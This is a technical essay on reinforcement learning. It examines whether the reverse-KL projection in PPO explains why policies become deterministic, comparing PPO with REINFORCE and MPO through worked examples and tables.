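# Why PPO's reversed KL projection is mode-seeking, and whether that is what makes policies deterministic

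## Policies, entropy and the two directions of KL divergence

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. It acts, receives rewards, and changes its behaviour to collect more of them. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is among the most widely used reinforcement learning algorithms. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) at OpenAI introduced it in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. Developers have since used it and its relatives to train large language models. A PPO agent draws its actions at random from learned probabilities, which make up its policy. These probabilities tend to sharpen during training, often until the policy is nearly deterministic, meaning that the agent picks almost the same action every time it meets the same situation.

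Training is meant to sharpen a policy somewhat, since some actions are better than others, but it is less clear why the sharpening goes so far, and often so early. In *An operator view of policy gradient methods*, Ghosh, Machado and Le Roux (2020) attribute this to the direction of a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and generally changes in value when the two are swapped. In their view, PPO builds an improved policy and then fits the agent's policy to it, with the two distributions in the order that favours the single best action. They add that this is why PPO needs clipping, which limits how far one update can move the policy.

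*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still makes this argument, going in one step from the premise that a language model's training loss is a reverse KL to the conclusion that training will favour a few peaks. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) argues instead that maximising expected reward causes the collapse by itself, whatever the exploration strategy or optimiser. A third explanation is the randomness of sampled gradient steps. To choose among these explanations, we need to know what reversing a KL divergence does and under what conditions it has any effect.

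### Policies, values and entropy

A policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability with which the agent chooses action a in state s. For a language model the state is the text so far and the action is the next token, a word or a piece of one. The action value Q(s,a) is the total reward the agent can expect after taking action a in state s and following its policy from then on. The advantage A(s,a) is Q minus the policy's average value in that state, so it is positive for actions that do better than the policy's own average. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are:

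H(π) = −Σ π(a|s) ln π(a|s), summed over the actions

A policy's entropy H is zero when the policy is deterministic and largest when all actions are equally likely. In entropy collapse, H falls to near zero during training, so the agent stops trying alternatives.

In a state with three actions and Q = (1.0, 0.9, 0.5), the first two actions are good and nearly equal, and the third is poor. A policy that starts with equal probabilities earns 0.8 on average, so the advantages are (0.2, 0.1, −0.3), and its entropy is ln 3, about 1.10. A policy that splits its choices evenly between the two good actions earns 0.95 with an entropy of 0.69. Always taking the first action earns 1.0 with an entropy of zero, so this last step to determinism adds only 0.05 of reward and removes all variety from the agent's choices.

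PPO belongs to the policy gradient methods, which adjust the parameters θ of the policy directly. Schulman and colleagues give the usual estimate of the direction in which to move them:

g = average over sampled steps of A(s,a) ∇ ln π(a|s)

The agent samples some actions, estimates the advantage of each, and changes its parameters to make actions with positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose the policy in the three-action example has one score (a logit) per action and converts the scores into probabilities with softmax. The exact gradient for each score is then π(a)A(a), which is (0.067, 0.033, −0.100) when all three actions are equally likely. The first small step makes both good actions more likely and the poor one less likely.

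Ghosh and colleagues split the same update into two steps. The improvement step uses the current policy to build a better one, the target policy μ. The agent may be unable to represent μ exactly, because its policy comes from a network that shares parameters across all states, or from a fixed family such as the Gaussians. The projection step therefore finds the representable policy closest to μ. Ghosh and colleagues note that a more modest target can be the better choice, because the projection may not get near a very ambitious one.

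The target that matters for PPO has probabilities proportional to exp(Q/τ), where τ is a temperature. *Greedification Operators for Policy Optimization* (Chan, Silva and colleagues, 2021) shows that this target is the distribution over actions that maximises average Q plus τ times entropy. In the three-action example, the target looks like this.

| Temperature τ | Target probabilities | Entropy |
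|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.398, 0.360, 0.242 | 1.08 |
| 0.1 | 0.727, 0.268, 0.005 | 0.61 |
| 0.01 | 0.99995, 0.00005, 0.00000 | 0.0005 |

At τ = 0.01 the target is effectively deterministic before any projection, so the direction of the KL divergence cannot cause that part of the sharpening.

### What each direction measures

For two distributions p and q over the same actions, the KL divergence is

KL(p || q) = Σ p(a) ln [p(a) / q(a)]

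KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree everywhere and positive otherwise. The distribution named first weights each logarithm, which makes the divergence asymmetric. Forward KL, KL(μ || π), averages over the target μ, while reverse KL, KL(π || μ), averages over the policy π.

Comparing the target at τ = 0.1 with two candidate policies shows the effect term by term. One policy gives each action a probability of 1/3, and the other is almost deterministic, with probabilities (0.99, 0.005, 0.005).

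| Contribution | Equal policy | Near-deterministic policy |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL, action 1 | 0.568 | −0.224 |
| Forward KL, action 2 | −0.059 | 1.065 |
| Forward KL, action 3 | −0.021 | 0.000 |
| Forward KL, total | 0.488 | 0.841 |
| Reverse KL, action 1 | −0.260 | 0.305 |
| Reverse KL, action 2 | 0.073 | −0.020 |
| Reverse KL, action 3 | 1.407 | 0.000 |
| Reverse KL, total | 1.220 | 0.285 |

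The two directions rank the candidates in opposite order because forward KL rises when the policy gives too little probability to actions the target favors, while reverse KL rises when the policy gives too much to actions the target rarely takes. Forward KL is high for the near-deterministic policy because the target gives action 2 a probability of 27% and the policy gives it half a percent, so the 27% multiplies a large logarithm. That omission adds little to reverse KL, where the weight is the policy's half percent. Reverse KL is high for the equal policy because that policy chooses action 3 a third of the time, and the target almost never does.

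*Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) gives a lower bound on the KL penalty for missing mass that depends only on how much probability each distribution puts on some group of actions. Suppose the target puts 40% there. If the policy puts 1% there, forward KL is at least 1.18. At 0.01% it is at least 3.01, and the bound goes to infinity as the policy's share goes to zero. Reverse KL is at least 0.46 when the policy's share is 1%, and the bound rises only to −ln 0.6, or about 0.51, when the policy drops the group altogether.

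Reverse KL penalizes a policy for collapsing to a single mode, but the penalty is finite. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on training image generators, makes the common claim that there is no penalty, because an action with zero probability under the policy contributes exactly zero to reverse KL. That contribution is zero, but probabilities sum to one, so any probability taken from one action must go to others, where the logarithm grows. In the three-action example, always taking action 1 gives a reverse KL of −ln 0.727, or 0.32, and an infinite forward KL.

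*Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) measures how misplaced mass affects both directions of KL divergence by comparing a Gaussian with a mixture that moves 5% of the mass to an invented peak six standard deviations away. With the Gaussian as the target, the invented peak adds about 0.05 to forward KL and about 0.70 to reverse KL. Moving the peak further out does not change forward KL, but reverse KL grows with the square of the distance.

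*TMPO* also cites Pinsker's inequality, which implies that if the forward KL is below δ, every probability is within √(δ/2) of its target. The paper presents this as a guarantee of diversity that reverse KL cannot offer. But the inequality holds in both directions, because the distance it bounds is symmetric. A reverse KL of 0.02 also means that no action's probability is off by more than 0.1. If the fit is good in either direction, the policy covers what the target covers, so the choice of direction makes a large difference only when the divergence stays well above zero.

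### Fitting one peak to two

The standard illustration deliberately uses a target that the policy cannot fit well. The target is a mixture of two Gaussians, 0.6 N(−2, 0.5²) + 0.4 N(2, 0.5²), and the policy must be a single Gaussian. An agent avoiding an obstacle might face a similar target, where steering left or right works but steering straight ahead causes a collision.

Minimising forward KL over Gaussians is equivalent to maximising the average log-likelihood of samples from the target. *Importance Weighted Score Matching for Diffusion Samplers with Enhanced Mode Coverage* (2025) shows that, for a mixture with equal weights, setting the derivatives to zero gives a Gaussian with the target's overall mean and variance. With the weights 0.6 and 0.4, the mean is −0.4 and the variance is 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.4 × 4² = 4.09, so the standard deviation is about 2.02. This Gaussian covers both peaks,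 but it is centred between them, and about 37% of its mass lies between −1 and 1, where the target has about 2%.

Reverse KL has no such neat solution, but its minima are easy to find when the peaks are far apart. *CoDMD* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a paper on fast video generation, proves the exact version for components that do not overlap. Where the left component has its mass, the target's density is 0.6 times that component's density. A policy that copies the left component therefore has a log ratio of −ln 0.6 wherever it has mass, and its reverse KL is 0.51. Copying the right component gives a reverse KL of −ln 0.4, or 0.92. The peaks in the example overlap so little that these figures hold to two decimals.

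| Single Gaussian | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Mean −0.4, standard deviation 2.02 | 0.72 | 2.10 |
| Mean −2, standard deviation 0.5 | 12.1 | 0.51 |
| Mean 2, standard deviation 0.5 | 18.5 | 0.92 |

This behaviour is why forward KL is called mass-covering and reverse KL is called mode-seeking, a mode being a peak of the distribution. The right-hand peak is a worse solution for reverse KL, but it is still a local minimum. To move from the right peak to the left, a narrow Gaussian would have to cross the valley between them, where its reverse KL reaches about 5.4, so an optimiser that starts near the right peak stays there.

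The term "mode-seeking" is slightly misleading about which peak reverse KL favours. Minka (2005) observes in *Divergence measures and message passing* that the best fit keeps the peak with the most mass, which need not be the highest. If the right-hand peak had a standard deviation of 0.2, it would be taller than the left one, 0.80 against 0.48, but reverse KL would still favour the left because the divergence from fitting each peak depends only on its weight, 0.6 for the left and 0.4 for the right. With a short list of separate actions, the distinction disappears because each action is a single point, and the mode of exp(Q/τ) is the action with the largest Q.

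A more serious qualification is that both behaviours arise because one Gaussian cannot match two peaks. Chan and colleagues note that if some setting of the parameters reproduces the target exactly, forward and reverse KL both reach their minimum at the target. In simulations in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) show that a Gaussian fitted to a two-peaked target covers both peaks or picks one, depending on the direction of the KL, while a flexible distribution with a free probability for every outcome comes close to the whole target in either direction. They count large language models among the flexible cases.

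The policy in the three-action example is flexible in this sense because it has one logit per action and can represent (0.727, 0.268, 0.005) exactly. A full projection in either direction of the KL divergence gives this distribution, so the mode-seeking direction does not make the policy deterministic.

The direction of the KL divergence may still affect how the policy changes during optimisation. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) finds that, even when the model can represent the target, minimising reverse KL can shift probability onto only some of the likely categories within a few gradient steps. This matters for PPO because it takes a limited number of steps before it builds a new target.

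A policy over a finite list of actions can also be inflexible. Minka gives an example of a target over two binary variables that always agree. Both are 0 with probability 1/4 and both are 1 with probability 3/4. Suppose the variables are two switches and the policy must set each one independently. The forward KL projection matches each switch's own frequency, so the switches disagree 3/8 of the time, which never happens under the target. Under reverse KL, any chance of disagreement makes the divergence infinite, so the best policy always turns both switches on, with a divergence of −ln 0.75, or about 0.29. Here the direction of the KL does turn a random target into a deterministic policy. A robot controller that chooses the setting of each joint independently has the same restriction.

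An agent can estimate reverse KL from the actions it already takes, whereas estimating forward KL requires samples from the target, which Chan and colleagues say may take a lot of computation to draw. But forward KL is convex in the logits of a softmax policy, which reverse KL generally is not, so gradient descent on forward KL cannot get stuck in an inferior local minimum.

### Three uses of KL in policy training

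Much of the confusion in this area arises because KL divergences enter policy training in three places, and a remark about the direction of one may not apply to the others.

Ghosh and colleagues make their claim about the projection step, where the divergence is between the policy and the improved target. All mentions of forward and reverse KL above refer to the divergence between these two.

Trust-region methods compare the new policy with the old one. Their purpose is to keep an update small, because the estimated advantages describe the old policy and become unreliable as the agent moves away from it. Trust Region Policy Optimization, the predecessor of PPO, maximises the average of rA, where r is the new policy's probability of an action divided by the old policy's, under the constraint

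KL(π_old || π_new) ≤ δ

Schulman and colleagues penalize the same quantity in one version of PPO and use clipping in the main one. The distances are small. For example, after the first PPO update on a simulated hopping robot, the KL between the old and new policies was about 0.02. Chan and colleagues class both Trust Region Policy Optimization and PPO as reverse-KL methods, although the old policy comes first in this formula, which might suggest that they are mass-covering. Chan and colleagues classify methods by the projection, and they explain that a constraint of this kind changes the target but leaves open how to project onto it.

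The remaining use belongs to language models. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that plain reward maximisation turns a language model into a degenerate distribution. The usual remedy is a penalty for moving away from a reference model π_ref, typically the model as it was before this stage of training:

maximise (average reward R) − β KL(π || π_ref)

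Here β is the weight of the reference penalty. This use of KL is the easiest to mistake for a projection, because it amounts to one when the policy is the first argument. GX-Chen and colleagues show that maximising the penalised reward is equivalent to minimising the reverse KL from the policy to a new target proportional to π_ref exp(R/β). When the reference model gives every action the same probability, that target has the same form as exp(Q/τ), with β in place of τ.

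Swapping the arguments of the penalty breaks the equivalence. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that the gradient of a reward with a forward penalty, KL(π_ref || π), is not in general the gradient of a forward KL to any fixed target. The optimum also has a different form, proportional to π_ref / (Λ − R), where Λ is a constant above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. In the three-action example, with R equal to Q, a uniform reference and β = 0.1, the reverse penalty gives (0.727, 0.268, 0.005) and the forward penalty gives about (0.712, 0.227, 0.061). The forward penalty spreads the policy more widely, but the extra probability goes to the worst action, and the second-best action gets less than under the reverse penalty.

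Experiments on the penalty therefore do not settle questions about the projection. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on mathematics with each direction of the reference penalty. The reverse penalty worked better, and the paper suggests this is because the forward penalty kept entropy higher than mathematical reasoning needs. This result concerns how to keep a model near its starting point, so it does not test the explanation by Ghosh and colleagues.

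## The case that the reversed projection causes determinism

Ghosh and colleagues (2020) explain PPO by comparing it with REINFORCE, an older algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992. A REINFORCE agent collects data, moves its parameters one small step along the policy gradient, discards the data and starts again. Ghosh and colleagues rewrite both algorithms in a form taken from value-based methods such as Q-learning, which learn action values instead of a policy. Researchers already described those methods as an operator that improves the value function, followed by a projection onto the functions that the agent can represent. In this form, REINFORCE and PPO have different targets, and their projections use opposite directions of KL divergence.

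### REINFORCE as a step on forward KL

The first derivation treats a whole run of the agent, with all its states and actions, as one trajectory x with total reward R(x). Suppose every R(x) is positive. Multiplying each trajectory's probability under the current policy, π_old, by its reward and rescaling gives a target that favours rewarding trajectories:

μ(x) = R(x) π_old(x) / J, where J is the average reward of π_old

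The forward KL from this target to a candidate policy π is Σ μ ln μ − Σ μ ln π. Only the second term depends on π, so the gradient is

∇ KL(μ || π) = −Σ μ(x) ∇ ln π(x) = −(1/J) Σ R(x) π_old(x) ∇ ln π(x)

At π = π_old, the last sum is the REINFORCE gradient, so an update is one gradient step that reduces the forward KL to μ. This is the paper's Proposition 1.

Proposition 3 repeats the argument for single actions. With V(s) for the policy's average value in state s, the target is

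μ(a|s) = Q(s,a) π_old(a|s) / V(s)

The projection sums the forward KL over states, weighting each state s by d(s)V(s), where d(s) is how often the old policy visits s. V(s) cancels when we take the gradient, leaving the usual policy gradient, Σ d(s) Σ π_old(a|s) Q(s,a) ∇ ln π(a|s).

In the three-action example, V is 0.8 and the target is (1.0, 0.9, 0.5) divided by 2.4, or (0.417, 0.375, 0.208). For a softmax policy, the negative gradient of the forward KL is the target minus the current probabilities, (0.083, 0.042, −0.125). Multiplying by V gives (0.067, 0.033, −0.100), the same policy gradient as before.

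Ghosh and colleagues also prove that the agent need not finish the projection to improve. If a new policy is closer to the target than the old one, measured by this weighted forward KL, it earns more reward (Proposition 6). In the three-action example, their lower bound on the reward of a policy that moves all the way to the target is 0.831, and the actual reward is 0.858.

The drawback of assuming positive rewards is that the REINFORCE target depends on any constant added to every Q. Adding 1 does not change which action is better, but it moves the target to (0.370, 0.352, 0.278), closer to equal probabilities. An exponential removes this dependence because adding a constant to every Q multiplies every exp(Q/τ) by the same factor.

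### PPO as a reverse projection

PPO takes several gradient steps on each batch of data, so after the first step it is evaluating a new policy with the old policy's actions. It corrects for this by multiplying each advantage by the probability ratio r. Averaged over the old policy's actions, rA becomes

Σ π_old(a|s) [π(a|s) / π_old(a|s)] A(s,a) = Σ π(a|s) A(s,a)

which is the new policy's average Q minus a constant. Leaving clipping aside, PPO therefore looks for the policy z with the highest average Q, while keeping the values and the visited states fixed at those of the old policy. Developers often add an entropy bonus with weight τ, although Schulman and colleagues treat it as optional and left it out of their robot experiments.

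Ghosh and colleagues recover this objective from a target μ = exp(Q/τ)/Z, where Z makes the probabilities sum to one, and a projection that minimises KL(z || μ). Since ln μ = Q/τ − ln Z, the divergence in one state is

KL(z || μ) = Σ z ln z − Σ z ln μ = −H(z) − (1/τ) Σ zQ + ln Z

Multiplying by τ gives

τ KL(z || μ) = τ ln Z − [Σ zQ + τH(z)]

The first term on the right does not depend on z, so minimising the reverse KL is the same as maximising Σ zQ + τH(z). At τ = 0.1 in the three-action example, the target scores 1.032 on this objective, the near-deterministic policy (0.99, 0.005, 0.005) scores 1.003, and the equal policy scores 0.910. Dividing each policy's shortfall from the target's score by τ gives the reverse KLs from the earlier comparison, 0.285 and 1.220.

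Equation 20 in the original has a misprint. It has arg min in front of Σ zQ + τH(z) where it should have arg max, both in the preprint and in the version that Ghosh and colleagues published at NeurIPS. Minimising that expression would put all the probability on the worst action.

The paper lists three differences between PPO and REINFORCE:

- PPO's target does not give extra weight to good states, because V(s) no longer appears in it.
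- PPO's target depends on the action values alone, whereas REINFORCE multiplies them by the old policy's probabilities.
- PPO puts the policy first in the KL divergence, and REINFORCE puts the target first.

Ghosh and colleagues consider the reversed KL particularly important because it concentrates the new policy on the action with the largest Q. They say this can quickly make the policy deterministic, especially without entropy regularisation, which is why clipping is needed. They also say that REINFORCE's forward KL naturally keeps the policy from becoming too deterministic.

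*An Adaptive Clipping Approach for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2018) is a precedent for reading PPO as a reverse projection. It defines a target policy in each sampled state and trains the agent by reducing KL(new policy || target).

### One full update

The table shows the policy each algorithm would reach if it started from equal probabilities and completed its projection. The last column gives KL(π_old || π_new), which trust-region methods limit.

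| Update | New policy | Average reward | Entropy | Distance from old policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 0.417, 0.375, 0.208 | 0.858 | 1.06 | 0.04 |
| PPO, τ = 1 | 0.398, 0.360, 0.242 | 0.843 | 1.08 | 0.02 |
| PPO, τ = 0.1 | 0.727, 0.268, 0.005 | 0.971 | 0.61 | 1.22 |
| PPO, τ = 0.01 | 0.99995, 0.00005, 0.00000 | 1.000 | 0.0005 | 18.9 |

PPO can make a policy deterministic in one update, as Ghosh and colleagues warn. REINFORCE cannot change the policy nearly as much, because it multiplies each probability by Q/V, which here is at most 1.25. PPO's exponential factor has no such limit. At τ = 0.01, a gap of 0.1 in value makes the first action about 22,000 times as likely as the second.

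A fast collapse can also reinforce itself, because the agent learns only about the actions it takes. Suppose the agent's early data make action 1 look worse than it is, with an estimated value of 0.8. At τ = 0.01, a full PPO update then puts nearly all the probability on action 2. The agent will try action 1 only about once in 22,000 visits, so it will take a long time to discover its mistake. After a REINFORCE update with the same wrong estimate, it would still try action 1 on 36% of visits.

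But the direction of the KL does not affect these figures, because this policy can match any target exactly. The PPO rows differ from the REINFORCE row because PPO has a different target, and they differ from one another because τ differs.

PPO also does not complete the projection. When all actions are equally likely, the entropy bonus has zero gradient, so PPO's first gradient step is identical to REINFORCE's at every temperature. The two algorithms differ only once PPO takes more steps on the same data. The hopping robot's first update covers a distance of about 0.02, which is similar to the distance in the τ = 1 row and about a sixtieth of the distance at τ = 0.1.

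### A case where the direction matters

The reversed KL can cause determinism by itself only if the policy cannot match its target. Sharing parameters across states can prevent a match. Suppose the policy must use the same action probabilities in two states that occur equally often. The action values are (1.0, 0.9, 0.5) in one state and (0.5, 0.9, 1.0) in the other. The best action in each state is the worst in the other, while action 2 is nearly as good as the best in both.

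Minimising the average forward KL gives the ordinary average of the two targets. Minimising the average reverse KL gives their geometric mean, rescaled to sum to one. This is proportional to exp(Q̄/τ), where Q̄ = (0.75, 0.9, 0.75) is the average of the two sets of values.

| Temperature | Forward projection | Reverse projection |
|---|---|---|
| τ = 0.1 | 0.366, 0.268, 0.366 | 0.154, 0.691, 0.154 |
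| τ = 0.01 | 0.500, 0.00005, 0.500 | 0.0000003, 0.9999994, 0.0000003 |

At τ = 0.01, the same two targets produce a deterministic policy under reverse KL and a policy close to 50/50 under forward KL. Ghosh and colleagues describe this effect. Real policy networks also share parameters across states, though they can usually distinguish the states to some degree.

The example also shows two limits of their description. The reverse projection chooses action 2, which does not have the largest Q in either state. The deterministic policy also earns more on average, 0.9 against the forward projection's 0.75, because the forward projection picks the worst action half the time.

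### MPO and the forward projection

Ghosh and colleagues support their claim about clipping with a second comparison, to Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation (MPO). Abdolmaleki, Springenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation*, introduced this algorithm at DeepMind, mainly for controlling simulated robots. MPO's target keeps the old policy and multiplies it by an exponential:

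μ(a|s) = π_old(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/τ) / Z(s)

The algorithm chooses τ by limiting how far the target may move from the old policy, measured by KL(μ || π_old). It then fits the new policy to the target with forward KL. To do this, it samples actions, gives those with higher Q more weight, and raises their log-probabilities in proportion to the weights, much as in supervised learning.

In *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces*, Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2021) give the target as πQ for the policy gradient (REINFORCE), exp(Q/τ) for PPO and π exp(Q/τ) for MPO. MPO's target combines the exponential in PPO's with the old policy π in REINFORCE's. Ghosh and colleagues say MPO does not need clipping because its KL is in the covering direction.

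MPO has no clipping, but it limits the projection by keeping KL(π_old || π_new) below a threshold while fitting the policy. Abdolmaleki and colleagues explain that this reduces the risk of overfitting the sampled actions. *V-MPO* (2019), a later version that learns from fresh data as PPO does, keeps the same kind of constraint. So MPO's success does not show that a forward projection works without a limit on the size of its updates.

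MPO's mode-covering projection does not keep its policy random either. Starting from equal probabilities, MPO and PPO have the same first target at a given τ, but their targets differ from the second update on. Suppose Q and τ = 0.1 stay fixed and each algorithm completes its projection. PPO, which uses the reverse KL, keeps the target (0.727, 0.268, 0.005) however often it updates. MPO, which uses the forward KL, multiplies by the exponential again at each update, giving (0.881, 0.119, 0.00004) after two updates and 0.99995 on the first action after ten. MPO becomes deterministic because its target includes the old policy, so each update sharpens the result of the one before. Repeated REINFORCE updates compound in the same way.

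### Earlier arguments about the direction

Before 2020, researchers disagreed about which of the two projections was safer for policy learning. Neumann (2011), in *Variational Inference for Policy Search in changing Situations*, compared them for robots that choose a whole movement at once. The paper uses the older names M-projection for forward KL and I-projection for reverse KL. Neumann preferred reverse KL because a Gaussian policy fitted with forward KL averages over good movements, and the average of two good movements may be bad.

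In one test, Neumann used a simulated cannon with an adjustable angle and launch speed. Several settings can hit the same target, so the reward has more than one peak. After training, the policy fitted with reverse KL missed by 0.08 metres on average, compared with 0.26 for forward KL. In a second task, a simulated two-jointed robot had to keep its balance after pushes of varying strength. Reverse KL again did better, scoring −51.2 against forward KL's −62.1 (higher is better).

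Neumann warned that reverse KL could settle on an inferior peak but did not observe this in the experiments. Neumann also described it as maximising exploration while avoiding bad outcomes, which is nearly the opposite of the later claim that it makes policies deterministic. Both descriptions fit the formula, because reverse KL contains −H(z), which rewards spread, and −Σ z ln μ, which penalises probability wherever the target is low. Which term dominates depends on how sharp the target is.

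*On Principled Entropy Exploration in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) argues that the reversed projection does cause determinism. Its "lift" and "project" steps correspond to the improvement and projection steps. Its first proposition shows that a KL penalty toward the old policy is equivalent to a reverse projection, for any set of representable policies. GX-Chen and colleagues later showed the same equivalence for a penalty toward the reference model.

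Mei and colleagues think an agent that learns by reverse projection gets stuck because reverse KL can drop some modes of the target. If the target later shifts towards behaviour that the policy has dropped, the agent cannot learn that this behaviour has become worthwhile, because it no longer samples it. They therefore add an entropy term to the lift and project with forward KL, which they say helps to avoid poor deterministic policies. Their terminology can mislead readers of the 2020 paper, because they call the forward, mean-seeking direction "reversed".

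Mei and colleagues tested the direction of the KL on a task of adding numbers written in reverse and on a simulated walking robot called Ant. The forward KL version learned better than a comparison algorithm that had the same entropy term but used reverse KL. This is closer to a test of the direction itself than anything in the 2020 paper. But the experiments measured reward, not how deterministic the policies became, and the robot experiments left out PPO because other algorithms had already outperformed it. Forward KL also has a weaker theoretical guarantee. Fully solving the reverse KL projection provably never lowers the expected reward, but with forward KL the guarantee covers only a substitute for the expected reward.

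How each agent uses its data may explain part of the disagreement. Neumann's algorithm fits the policy to a long history of past attempts, so a good movement stays in the data even after the policy stops producing it. Mei and colleagues draw samples from the current policy, as PPO does, so a dropped action soon disappears from the data too. This makes their argument more relevant to PPO.

### What the 2020 paper proves

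Ghosh and colleagues prove most of their results for REINFORCE and its variants. For PPO, they show that the chosen target and projection lead to PPO's objective with an entropy bonus, and the algebra is correct if arg min is replaced with arg max. They give no theorem or experiment specifically for the claim that this quickly leads to deterministic policies. Their analysis also uses exact gradients throughout, so it cannot show how much of the collapse in practice comes from sampling noise.

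PPO's operators also lack some of the guarantees that the paper proves for REINFORCE. The improvement step should raise the reward, but PPO's target, exp(Q/τ), doesn't depend on the old policy and can earn less than it. In the three-action example, an agent that already plays (0.99, 0.005, 0.005) earns 0.997, while the PPO target at τ = 1 earns 0.843. The target has a higher sum of reward and entropy, and it would make this agent less deterministic.

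The paper's only experiments use a small grid of four rooms, where the agent has to reach the opposite corner. They compare targets proportional to the old policy times a power of Q, from Q to Q⁴. With a forward KL projection, learning was faster at first with higher powers, but the final policies were worse. Projecting with a different divergence, matched to the power, avoided this. None of the experiments used PPO or a reversed KL.

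For these targets, Ghosh and colleagues attribute determinism to the improvement step. They note that when the policy can set each state's action probabilities independently, the projection can be ignored, and the policy becomes more deterministic as the exponent on Q increases. By the same reasoning, PPO's policy becomes more deterministic as τ falls.

It is also unclear whether an update is inherently forward-KL or reverse-KL. Chan and colleagues place the basic actor-critic method, which follows the same policy gradient as REINFORCE, among the reverse-KL algorithms. As τ goes to zero, τ KL(z || μ) becomes the largest Q minus Σ zQ, and one gradient step on this quantity from the current policy is exactly a policy gradient step. The update that Ghosh and colleagues derive from a forward KL to Qπ is therefore also a step on a reverse-KL objective.

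*Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) later used this freedom to choose the other direction. It trains teams of agents with a form of PPO that sets negative advantages to zero, and its operator analysis gives this method the forward projection of REINFORCE. The two directions lead to different policies only if the agent keeps taking steps towards a fixed target, so whether the reversed projection explains determinism depends on what happens during PPO's repeated passes over its data.

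Schulman and colleagues have some evidence about those passes from seven simulated robot tasks, run without an entropy bonus. PPO scored 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 with no limit on the update, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 the best result. The average was negative because of one task, where the trained robot did far worse than a random policy. The results confirm that PPO needs some limit, but not necessarily clipping, since penalties on the KL between the old and new policies scored between 0.62 and 0.74. They don't suggest that the mode-seeking direction is the reason PPO needs a limit. Schulman and colleagues blame excessively large updates, and they did not report entropy. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) likewise presents clipping as a way to discourage large updates.

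They also tried taking several steps on the average of A ln π, the ordinary policy gradient objective, which has the same form as a forward-KL fit but with advantages in place of positive values. Without clipping, the results were as bad as those of unclipped PPO or worse, which suggests that this form alone does not keep updates safe. A likely reason is that advantages can be negative. In the three-action example, the objective is (0.2 ln π₁ + 0.1 ln π₂ − 0.3 ln π₃)/3, which grows without limit as the probability of action 3 goes to zero. The protection that Ghosh and colleagues attribute to forward KL requires positive weights, so REINFORCE loses it over repeated steps when it uses advantages, as most policy gradient methods do.

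## The case that the objective causes determinism

PPO policies may become deterministic simply because a deterministic policy earns the most reward. In a single state, a policy's expected reward is

J(π) = Σ π(a) Q(a)

which is linear in the action probabilities. Moving 1% of probability from one action to another changes J by 1% of the gap between their values, no matter how much has already moved. In the three-action example, J = 1 − 0.1π₂ − 0.5π₃, where π₂ and π₃ are the probabilities of the second and third actions. The reward keeps rising at the same rate until both are zero, so no mixture does as well as always taking action 1.

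A policy that mixes actions can be optimal only if those actions tie for the highest reward. If action 2 were also worth 1.0, every split between the first two actions would be optimal, with an expected reward of 1.0.

With many states, expected reward is no longer linear in the action probabilities, because early choices affect which states the agent reaches later. Still, by a standard result, at least one deterministic policy is optimal whenever the agent can see the full state. An entropy bonus changes this by making the optimal policy give every action some probability.

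The objective can explain determinism without the KL divergence. When there is no entropy regularisation, τ is zero and the target exp(Q/τ) has all its probability on the best action. A policy that matches this target is deterministic whichever distribution comes first in the KL. Ghosh and colleagues say that the reversed projection leads to determinism especially in this case, where the target is already deterministic.

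### Where the direction drops out

If the policy can represent the target, a completed projection gives the same answer in both directions. The direction also makes no difference to the first gradient step on each new batch of data. Without clipping or an entropy bonus, the gradient of PPO's objective is

Σ π(a) Q(a) ∇ ln π(a)

PPO's first step, taken while π is still π_old, is exactly REINFORCE's step on the forward KL to its target, Qπ_old/V. Ghosh and colleagues similarly note that both objectives approximate the true expected reward, matching its value and slope at the current policy and differing only further away.

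The two gradients differ from the second step on. In the forward-KL objective, the weight on each ∇ ln π(a) stays at π_old(a)Q(a). In PPO's objective, the weight is π(a)Q(a), which is larger by the probability ratio r. Once an action has become 20% more likely, PPO gives it 20% more weight than the forward-KL objective does. With the usual settings, PPO's clip removes the incentive for further increases at about that point. Without a clip, r can reach 3 for an action that starts at a probability of 1/3, which triples the weight. The direction of the KL can therefore affect how quickly a policy sharpens within one batch, but the effect is zero at the first step and grows with the size of the update.

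### Repeated forward projections

Ghosh and colleagues say that REINFORCE's forward KL naturally prevents the new policy from becoming too deterministic. That is a fair description of one update, but training consists of many, and each one multiplies the current probabilities by Q again. If Q stays fixed and the agent completes every projection, then starting from equal probabilities

π_t(a) is proportional to Q(a)^t

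| Full REINFORCE updates | Policy | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 0.417, 0.375, 0.208 | 1.06 |
| 10 | 0.741, 0.258, 0.001 | 0.58 |
| 44 | 0.990, 0.010, 0.000 | 0.05 |

Every projection in this table uses forward KL and matches its target exactly, yet the policy becomes deterministic. After ten updates it is more concentrated than PPO's policy at τ = 0.1, which gives the first action a probability of 0.727 no matter how long training continues.

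When a policy can match every target, Ghosh and colleagues write the result of several updates as the initial policy times the product of the Q functions from those updates, but they do not connect this formula to their claim about the covering direction. Q usually changes during training because it depends on the agent's later behaviour, but an action that keeps a steady lead in Q will still eventually dominate the product.

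Adding a constant to the rewards changes how quickly the policy converges, but not the policy it converges to. With 1 added to every Q, the first action's probability takes 90 updates to reach 0.99 instead of 44. Ghosh and colleagues note that shifting rewards upwards to make them positive may slow convergence.

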